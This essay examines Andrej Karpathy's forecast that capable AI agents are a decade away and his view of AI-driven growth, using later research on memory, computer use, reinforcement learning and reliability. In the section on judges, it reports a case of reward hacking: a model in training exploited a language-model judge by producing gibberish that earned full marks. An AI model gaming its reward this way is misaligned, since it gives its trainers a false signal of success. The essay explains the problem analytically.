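# Andrej Karpathy's "decade of agents" and the claim that the intelligence explosion is centuries old

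## The October 2025 interview and what it claimed

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. On 17 October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a nearly two-and-a-half-hour interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People have argued ever since about two claims he made in it. The first was that AI systems able to work like an employee were about ten years off. The second was that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI and progress feeds on itself, has been under way for a very long time, so AI will blend into economic growth of about two percent a year.

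Karpathy came to neural networks at the University of Toronto, where by chance he worked near Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, when the subject was still a sideline. He later built a well-known deep-learning course at Stanford. At OpenAI he worked on a program that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks that project came far too early, because nobody yet had a language model to build it on. The newsletter Understanding AI calls him "something of an elder statesman" of the industry and notes that people credit him with the phrase "vibe coding", which means telling a model what you want and letting it write the code.

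In October 2025 he worked at no AI laboratory. He was running Eureka Labs, his education company, and preparing its first course. Just before the recording he had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that take a student through every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. Much of what he told Patel about the weakness of AI at programming came from that project. (He changed his mind about coding agents within about two months, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts, and in May 2026 he joined the AI company Anthropic.)

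Karpathy told Patel that he coined "decade of agents" in response to somebody's claim that 2025 would be "the year of agents", though he no longer knew whose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the claim to Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had used nearly the same words. Karpathy objected to the date, but he called the tools extremely impressive and used them every day.

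### The terms

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Programmers often call a language model an "agent" when it works with tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this with software. Karpathy meant something more demanding, "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". His test is whether you would give the system work that you now give to a person on your staff. In October 2025 he said you would not, because agents "just don't work".

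Karpathy defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He says OpenAI started with this definition, and he still uses it. Most people now leave out physical work, which he calls a major concession. He guesses that work someone could do from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy, but admits that he does not know the numbers. thezvi estimates roughly 75 percent by counting the desk-bound share of mixed jobs and weighting it by value, but his starting figures came from a language model. Neither figure is very reliable. Karpathy points out that even the lower estimate amounts to a few trillion dollars of work in the United States alone.

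"Takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People disagree about how fast it would be and whether it would happen in a jump. The usual explanation for why it might be fast is an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes able to do AI research and each generation helps build a better one sooner.

The interview's title presents the decade as a forecast for AGI, but in the conversation Karpathy applies it to agents that could stand in for an employee, and to working through everything they lack. thezvi found a decade absurdly long for useful agents and merely slow for full AGI, and suspected that Karpathy's standard for an agent was close to AGI. That seems right, because an intern who can take on whatever the office needs, and learn it on the job, is most of the way to Karpathy's definition of AGI with the physical work removed.

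### Seven premises

Karpathy was talking, and he did not lay his case out in steps. It comes apart into these:

1. An agent worth the name is something you could employ.
2. Present systems lack abilities that an employee has. Karpathy mentions intelligence, the handling of images and sound as well as text, the use of a computer, and continual learning, by which he means that you can tell the system something once and it will remember.
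3. Reliability comes slowly. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has earned one nine, and each further nine (99 percent, 99.9 percent) takes about as much work as the one before. In five years at Tesla, he recalls, his team got through two or three.
4. Models write poor code where the code has to be new. They did well on routine passages of nanochat and were "not net useful" on the rest.
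5. AI is an extension of computing. Compilers, code editors and search engines already helped engineers to build the next round of tools, so technology has been improving itself for as long as there have been tools of this kind.
6. Technology spreads slowly. Karpathy went looking for computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and could not find them. Each had arrived too gradually to bend the line.
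7. Growth will therefore stay near two percent a year, with AI as one more of the things that keep it there.

The first four premises concern timing, the last three concern growth, and neither group follows from the other. Suppose Karpathy is right about the decade, and a system that can do any desk job arrives in 2035. Patel expects growth to "blow up" then, because such a system would be labour itself, as if ten billion more people had joined the economy. He can expect this and still accept everything Karpathy says about missing abilities and slow progress on reliability. He told Karpathy that he was not talking about the language models of 2025. Someone could also consistently expect employable agents by 2027 but think that firms will need decades to reorganise around them, with growth hardly changing in the meantime.

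The two halves do connect at the fourth premise. The standard story of an explosion begins with AI taking over AI engineering, which consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before. When Patel made this connection, Karpathy agreed that it was part of why his timelines were longer. But models' weakness at writing new code is an obstacle only until they improve, and what happens then depends on the last three premises.

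Karpathy also held the two claims with different kinds of confidence. He said the decade estimate was intuition, and it has no model behind it. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy answered that he had watched people make predictions in AI for about fifteen years, that the remaining problems looked difficult but tractable, and that "if I just average it out" it felt like a decade. On growth he gave a definite forecast, but told Patel he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another".

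### What two percent means

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. If the rate is constant, output grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent a year, and in under four years at 20 percent, the figure Patel had in mind for a world with AGI. Over 50 years, 2 percent growth multiplies output by about 2.7, and 20 percent growth by about 9,100. If the rate itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last.

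Karpathy's wording shifted between accelerating growth and steady exponential growth. Patel asked whether AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, in which the growth rate itself rises, and Karpathy said yes. A moment later he said that technologies always average out into "the same exponential", though he added that this exponential would "get extremely vertical" and that living through it would feel very foreign. When Patel asked outright whether the rate would change, Karpathy answered that he expected "the same pattern". thezvi complained that Karpathy should pick a side, since he seemed to want both an accelerating explosion and growth fixed at 2 percent as if by a law of nature.

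Karpathy contradicts himself less if "explosion" means only that growth adds up to a great deal. An economy of size 100 that grows at 2 percent a year adds 2 units in its first year and about 5.4 in its fifty-first. Plotted for long enough on a linear axis, this growth does look like a wall, but it looks like one from any date, and people in 1900 could have drawn the same picture. Most people use "intelligence explosion" to mean that the doublings themselves come faster, which a steady 2 percent rules out for the economy as a whole. The dispute is about this acceleration, which Karpathy's use of the term leaves out.

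### Earlier versions of the decade

The slogan was four months old by then. Karpathy had used it in a keynote at AI Startup School, run in San Francisco by the start-up investor Y Combinator. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) dates the talk to 17 June, and Y Combinator's video, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), followed two days later. The talk was mainly about "Software 3.0", Karpathy's name for programming a language model in plain English. In his numbering, software 1.0 is code that people write by hand, and 2.0 is the weights of a trained network. tmfnk's notes on the lecture, *Software in the era of AI by Andrej Karpathy*, give its main thesis as that this is the decade of agents, not the year. The video's chapter list includes sections on applications with "partial autonomy" and on lessons from Tesla's Autopilot, so Karpathy was already making the comparison with self-driving.

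A still older version turned up in July 2026, when the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn carried *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest view of agents"), an article by AI寒武纪. In the talk it describes, Karpathy says that agents, like self-driving cars and virtual reality, are easy to imagine and demonstrate but take ten years to turn into a product. He also recalls the 2016 web-page project and says that the right move at the time would have been to forget about agents and build language models.

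The article presents all this as new and doesn't date the talk, but the contents can hardly come from 2026. Karpathy speaks as someone who has returned to agents after working on self-driving, so the talk came after he left Tesla in 2022. He says that people building agents probably don't need reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and that independent developers are ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because the big laboratories have no secret head start. By October 2025, the agents he used daily came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most likely date is 2023. If so, his estimate was still ten years rather than eight when he spoke to Patel, which fits an estimate based on a general feeling for how long such things take.

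### The reception and the clarifying post

A Hacker News thread about the interview, titled *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, drew 932 points and 821 comments within about a day. Roytburg quoted an executive who wrote that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. She contrasted Karpathy's decade with other forecasts at the time: Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030.

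The bubble reading fits the transcript poorly. When Patel asked whether the industry was building too many data centres, Karpathy brought up the railways and the telecoms boom of the 1990s, then said he did not know that there was overbuilding and expected the world to "gobble up" the capacity. Aware of how he was coming across, he told Patel, "I'm actually optimistic", and explained that he was reacting to very fast timelines online, which he attributed largely to fundraising and attention-seeking.

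Some of the more useful replies were about definitions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, but he saw that Karpathy meant something else by the word. He agreed that agents that replace a human and learn on the job were certainly not coming in 2025, but said that coding agents that are very good at running tools in a loop were "here already". By this looser definition, the agents that Karpathy placed a decade away had arrived before he spoke. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, made a similar point about AGI, calling Karpathy's definition a good pure one but not the best to use now.

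Karpathy answered within days in a long post on X. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he wrote that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one hears at AI house parties in San Francisco, but still quite optimistic compared with the views of a growing number of sceptics and deniers. Roytburg quotes another line from the post, that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". thezvi inferred from the ratio that the party guests expect AGI in one or two years. The people thezvi followed mostly expected it in four to ten years, which put Karpathy's forecast on the slow side but within their range.

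## The abilities that agents were said to lack

Karpathy told Patel that agents would take a decade because they lacked specific abilities. Any user can notice some of these gaps, such as a model's failure to remember an instruction. Others come from how laboratories train models, and he spent longer on those. His ten-year estimate depends on how hard these problems are, and researchers have worked on most of them since.

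### Learning on the job

A language model stores information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training ends before release, and the weights then stay fixed. Whatever a user tells the model goes into the context window, the text that the model can read at one time, and disappears when the session ends. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the context window to working memory.

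Patel compared how much information a model stores per token (a word or piece of a word) during training and in use. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each one. In use, the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much.

Continual learning would let a model store some of the information from its context window in its weights. Karpathy thinks people do something like this when they sleep, clearing the day's context and storing part of it in the brain itself. A model has no such phase, so it must be given the same information again in each session. He suggested that the system could review what happened, write practice material about it and train on that material. Each user might get a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that can be trained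 without changing the main network. Patel asked whether the ability would emerge if training rewarded models for remembering across sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always restarts with an empty context window.

You can't just keep training the weights, because new material overwrites old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The article also shows that experts disagreed widely about the problem in 2025. Patel did not expect a solution within a few years. Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

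By May 2026 researchers had built something very close to Karpathy's sketch. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes a model that extracts facts from recent conversations, turns each fact into a varied set of short dialogues and trains a LoRA on them. The paper compares this with compaction, the method coding assistants use now, in which the model summarises a full context and continues from the summary. Across ten long software sessions, training preserved 80.4 percent of the knowledge, compared with 36.8 percent after three rounds of compaction.

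Several other groups took up the sleep idea at about the same time:

- In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the network makes repeated passes over its context and stores the result in fast-changing weights before it discards the text.
- *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) reports that moving context into weights beat relying on the context alone.
- *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose which of its own layers to update, with a reward that counts both what it picks up and what it forgets.

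These are research systems, and ten sessions is a small test. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* says that production assistants overwhelmingly leave each user's weights frozen. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an undated essay, says that no frontier model can learn through its weights after release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that, as a result, a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

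Working agents have notes and long contexts instead. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent improves with experience, separately from what its model could already do. Agents often read too much into the latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Agents with systems built to manage memory did worse than those that kept the history in the context.

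In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the argument that a long enough context might make weight updates unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of work in its context window. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, the best agent wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, and the median task takes a person 1.6 hours. At that rate, 1,000 working hours produce about 140 million tokens, which would take up 45 terabytes at Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token. An agent need not keep every token, and newer designs store less for each one, but they would have to store far less. Karpathy expected longer contexts to help but still thought that some information had to reach the weights. The evidence so far supports him, though after the progress of 2026, ten years seems long for this problem.

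### Using a computer

Much office work goes through screens designed for people, so an agent that handles only text can do only part of an office job. Karpathy thinks agents took on coding first because code is text, and because programmers already had software that displays exactly what changed in a file. Slides have a layout as well as words, and nobody had built a comparable way to show an agent's changes to them.

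Computer use looks solved on the original OSWorld test, but a typical task there takes a person about two minutes. The test has 369 tasks on a real desktop, and people completed 72.36 percent of them when the best model completed 12.24 percent. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that frontier agents had passed 85 percent on a revised version by July 2026, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above the human level.

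*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It follows a guide, takes amounts from messy receipts, checks them against emails and bank records, and finds the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the agent has to ask the user because the evidence is inconsistent.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, and full completion requires passing all of them. The table also includes the developer's own August figures for its largest model, taken from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

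| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | *Qwen-CUA* |

Qwen-CUA-Max's lead in full completion is less than one task out of 108. Full completion is the relevant measure for Karpathy's test of an employee, since a half-filed expense claim is of little use. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, whether or not it finished.

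The agents could mostly operate the software, but they failed because they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. One agent noticed that the disk had 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway. Vision was a smaller problem than Karpathy's list suggests. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2 percent partial credit, slightly above its overall score, though Opus 4.7 fell to 43.9 percent. The agents were weakest at finding information that the instructions left out and keeping track of it, which depends more on memory than on vision.

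Laboratories have released stronger models since June, so these scores may already understate what agents can do. Newer scores aren't always comparable with the 20.6 percent. *RSIAgent* (2026), for instance, uses an August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline.

Progress in computer use has been slow even though a program can often check whether the agent ordered the right item. Patel's essay argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it in identical conditions. Coding agents can practise on copies of a repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise buying things on its site, and building imitation websites takes a lot of labour. *OSWorld 2.0* supports this point, since it required 31 self-hosted websites and a small group of trained annotators produced about 90 percent of its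 tasks. If Patel is right, computer use is short of practice material more than ideas, and a rich company can buy that material in much less than ten years.

### Reasoning with less knowledge

Karpathy says that a model trained on the internet picks up facts and, separately, learns general ways of solving problems. He thinks the facts get in the way. A model that has seen the usual solution thousands of times drifts back to it when the situation calls for another, as happened with his unconventional code in nanochat. This matters well beyond programming, because an employee constantly meets local habits that no website describes.

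His remedy is a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of thought, loses most of the memorised knowledge and looks facts up. He told Patel that a language model can memorise a random string after one or two passes in training, which no person can do. He considers people's poor memory an advantage, because it forces them to look for general patterns. He guessed that a good core might need only a billion weights, since today's models use most of their weights to compress junk from the web. Patel wondered why it would need even that many, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion weights, already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion.

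Developers had not moved to small cores by August 2026, at least for computer use. Qwen-CUA-Max, for example, has more than a trillion weights. The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* also raise a difficulty for the idea, because a model that knows little must be good at finding and retaining information, and agents were weakest at this. The best evidence for the original complaint came from coding agents, about which Karpathy soon changed his mind. A cognitive core may be a good way to build a cheaper or more flexible model, but it is hard to see why an employable agent has to wait for one.

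### One score for thousands of steps

Most of the recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning, and Karpathy called it "terrible", though better than what came before. His example is a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training then makes every token of a successful attempt more likely. The basic formula, the policy gradient, is:

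$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

θ stands for the weights and J for the average reward that training is meant to raise. π(a|s) is the probability the model gives to token a after the text s, and T is the number of tokens in the attempt. R is the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. R − b is outside the sum, so every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier.

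Suppose 3 of 100 attempts succeed. The baseline is 0.03, so the multiplier is 0.97 for every token in a successful attempt and −0.03 for every token in a failed one. If a successful attempt includes 500 tokens on a wrong idea, training reinforces each of them as strongly as each token in the step that solved the problem.

Over enough attempts this evens out. A useless habit that is equally common in successes and failures gets an upward push of 3 × 0.97 = 2.91 and a downward push of 97 × 0.03 = 2.91, which cancel. But with only three successes, chance largely decides which bad habits they share, so any one batch is very noisy even though the method pushes in the right direction on average.

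There is also little information in the score. When 3 percent of attempts succeed, one outcome carries on average

$$-0.03\log_2 0.03 - 0.97\log_2 0.97 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits.}$$

If each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, that is about 0.00004 bits per token, and all 100 attempts together yield about 19 bits from half a million tokens. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the work to see which parts had helped.

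This makes reinforcement learning expensive, but it doesn't mean that the method fails, and developers can pay for it. Patel's essay gives the optimists' reply that models may be a million times less efficient than people at learning from examples, but a developer pays for that learning once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Reinforcement learning may also help with the memory problem. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that training with automatically checkable rewards can improve how agents use the experience they retain.

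### Fooling the judge, and training on one's own output

An obvious improvement is to grade every step, which researchers call process supervision. Laboratories use another language model to grade partial solutions because, unlike final answers, they can't easily be checked against an answer key.

Karpathy described one such attempt to Patel. The reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. The judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Its training had included no such text, so the score it gave was arbitrary, and reinforcement learning searches very thoroughly for whatever scores well. Developers can train the judge to give "dhdhdhdh" a zero, but a network with billions of weights will still misjudge other unfamiliar text. Karpathy thinks a judge of this kind may work for 10 or 20 rounds of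 training but not for 100 or 1,000.

*OSWorld 2.0* guarded against the danger even though it is a test and nobody is training against its score. It limited model judges to 11.53 percent of the total marks and checked the rest for loopholes, which ordinary code can also have. For example, a checker that looks only at the waypoints of a walking route will accept a driving route through the same waypoints.

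Karpathy himself prefers models that review their work, write examples from it and learn from those. But he also sees a problem with this approach, because a model's answers vary little. ChatGPT, he says, has about three jokes. Each answer looks fine by itself, and you see how alike they are only when you ask ten times. A model that trains on its own thoughts about a book learns from this narrow range, and the range shrinks further.

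Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's comments on a chapter takes an unusual line, and the next round of training uses 100 of the model's own comments. The chance that none of them takes that line is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the training data contains no example of it, and common ideas take its place. Training can reward variety directly, but then the model may start using rare words or a private language. Karpathy adds that companies have little reason to work hard on this, since most customers want a correct answer more than an unusual one.

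*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* offers some reassurance, because its model learned from dialogues written by a language model and kept far more knowledge as a result. But each dialogue started from a fact in a real conversation, which supplied the outside material that Karpathy says a mind needs. Training a system this way every night for a year would be a harder test of his worry.

### Culture and self-play

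People also learn from each other, and Karpathy counted the lack of any equivalent among models as one of the obstacles. He described two possible equivalents, culture and self-play. By culture he meant a body of knowledge that models build up for their own use. The simplest version is a large scratchpad that a model edits as it works, and a more ambitious one is a book that one model writes for others to read. In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did. He suggested that one language model could invent harder and harder problems for another to solve. He had not seen either idea convincingly achieved with language models.

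A scratchpad is easy to build, and agents already keep notes, but it is hard to write notes that help later. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems performed worse than the plain history. Self-play is limited by the need to judge results. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can check whether code passes a test. But when a model invents business problems, somebody has to judge the answers, which brings back the problem that judges can be fooled.

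An employable agent may not need culture of this kind. A firm has its own manuals and records, and an intern needs to use them more than to start a new tradition. Karpathy thought models could not yet create such a culture because they were still like gifted children. This is a judgement about their general ability, so it does not add a separate obstacle to his list.

### Where ten years comes from

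Karpathy's ten-year estimate was an average of intuitions, and the main lesson behind them was that people try to build complete agents too early. Examples included the systems that researchers trained to play Atari games from about 2013 and his own web-page project at OpenAI. In 2025 he suspected that agents still lacked some of the groundwork.

Karpathy told Patel that teaching models to imitate good conversations had taken two to three years of work, that reinforcement learning came next, and that the field needed "three or four or five more" advances of this size. At two to three years each, those advances would take 6 to 15 years, with about ten in the middle. Karpathy did not do this calculation, but it fits his estimate of a decade. Both assume that the advances come one after another. In 2026 different groups worked on memory and computer use at the same time, and if the problems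 can be solved in parallel, the total is only as long as the slowest one takes.

He also drew on a 2022 experiment in which he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and tested how much he could improve it with 33 years of later ideas. The original data no longer existed, so he made a close substitute of 7,291 training images. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. A modern loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) raised the errors to 87. A newer optimiser lowered them to 72, and shifting the images slightly during training lowered them to 43. Two further changes to the network, along with longer training, reduced the errors to 32, about 60 percent below the initial 82, which he rounded to a half in the interview. When he also used about seven times as much data, the errors fell to 24.

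Karpathy concluded that algorithms, data and computing power all have to improve together, and that no single one dominates. He expects the same of the next decade, with "everything plus 20%". This is a reasonable argument against a sudden leap from one clever idea, but it is weak evidence about dates. The network had fewer than 10,000 weights, and many later inventions help only in much larger ones, so the exercise understates the gains from better algorithms. It also doesn't show how many 20 percent improvements a model would need before it could do an employee's job.

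Other forecasters reach very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To meet the 2028 criteria, a system must pass a set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The 2032 criteria include a robotics test, assembling a model car, and so cover some of the physical work that Karpathy lets people leave out, but neither set of criteria includes whether a firm would hire the system.

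The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported much later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong track records, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its standard is also much higher than Karpathy's human level, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An agent employable as an intern could arrive many years earlier.

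The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on measured trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or roughly two and a half years. However, the trend comes largely from software tasks with clear success criteria, and *OSWorld 2.0* found that such progress carries over only partly to office work on a screen. Whether Karpathy's 2035 is too late depends mostly on how quickly agents' performance on office work catches up with their performance on software tasks.

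## Why each gain in reliability takes so long

An agent that does an office task once may fail at it the next day, and a firm can leave the work to it only if failures are rare. Karpathy uses the phrase "march of nines" for his rule that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes the same amount of work. He drew the rule from his work on self-driving cars, and told Patel that this experience lengthened his timelines for agents.

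### From a perfect ride to a product

In 1986 a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, now the self-driving arm of Google's parent, Alphabet, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto in a car that drove itself perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. His years at Tesla changed his mind. He found that for each nine of reliability after the first, engineers have to find and fix one rare situation after another, and they can't skip any where a failure might injure somebody.

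He also does not consider self-driving finished. In October 2025 he said that Waymo ran very few cars because they were not yet economical, and that the job would be done when people no longer needed a driver's licence.

Waymo has grown quickly since then. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought the public service to 14 cities. The fleet passed 4,000 vehicles, according to *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026), and the newest minivan is meant to cut operating costs, which Karpathy had complained about. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla offers driverless rides in several cities, including Austin,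 Dallas, Houston and Miami. Karpathy had called Tesla's approach more scalable, but so far Waymo is widening its lead.

Twelve years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and the fourteenth city, so he is right about the gap between demonstration and product. Waymo's recent expansion fits his view less well, since at least 11 of the 14 cities on dpa-AFX's list opened in or after March 2025. Patel had suggested that once a system has the basic abilities, taking it somewhere new is hard but not a ten-year task, and the expansion looks like that. Still, 4,000 cars are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of vehicles on American roads, and by the driving-licence standard the work is far from finished.

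Fleet size is also a poor measure of how many nines of reliability a system has reached; crashes per mile and remote workers per car would be better. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet figures (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and Bloomberg had to estimate them region by region. Karpathy suspected that remote staff do more than passengers realise, and said that the industry had moved the driver to "somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo, so this is an informed guess.

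### How small errors add up

A long task is a chain of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never repairs one. Then it completes a task of n steps with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it needs to get about 99.99 percent of steps right.

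When errors are rare, a task of n steps, each with probability p of success, has a roughly n(1 − p) chance of failure. Adding a nine to per-step reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, therefore lets an agent do the same task with about a tenth of the failures or a task ten times as long with about the same failure rate, but not both.

The number of nines also depends on the unit being measured. Patel put a human driver's rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles. That is 99.99975 percent reliability per mile, or five nines, but only four nines for a ten-mile trip. Karpathy's "works 90 percent of the time" doesn't specify a unit, and people who disagree about how many nines an agent needs may be counting different things.

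### The half-life of an agent

Counting an agent's steps is difficult because there is no agreed definition of a step. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80 percent of the time.

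Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to get from one standard to another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) he suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

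Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's example is an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work, which has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task that the agent can do at some other success rate q is

$$t_q = h \log_2(1/q).$$

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, this gives about 5 hours at 80 percent, 2.4 hours at 90 percent, 14 minutes at 99 percent and 83 seconds at 99.9 percent. The same system can seem able to handle two days' work or less than a quarter of an hour's, depending on the success rate you ask for.

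Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. If it was right, long tasks probably consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to recover better. About half of the people in METR's sample succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would leave about 6 percent succeeding at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent did. Ord warned that this apparent advantage could come from mixing people of different ability.

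### What METR's measurements can tell us

The half-life model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

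Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Mordi reported that on METR's older set of tasks it had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, while the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview is inconclusive, because METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for its 50 percent horizon and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The model would put its 80 percent horizon at 5 hours or more.

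Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff told people not to accept such results without question.

Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 may come from measurement error. METR (2026) noted in March that errors in the recorded human times tend to push 80 percent horizons down and, for the strongest models, 50 percent horizons up. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60 percent.

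The measured horizons are for success rates of 50 and 80 percent, but the march of nines only starts at 90. METR said in the original paper that it did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95 percent. Any figure for 99 percent, including the 14 minutes above, is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data.

Hamilton (2026) showed how heavily. He fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, κ, and lets the failure rate change as tasks get longer:

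$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

When κ = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls during a task, so an agent that has got through the start becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

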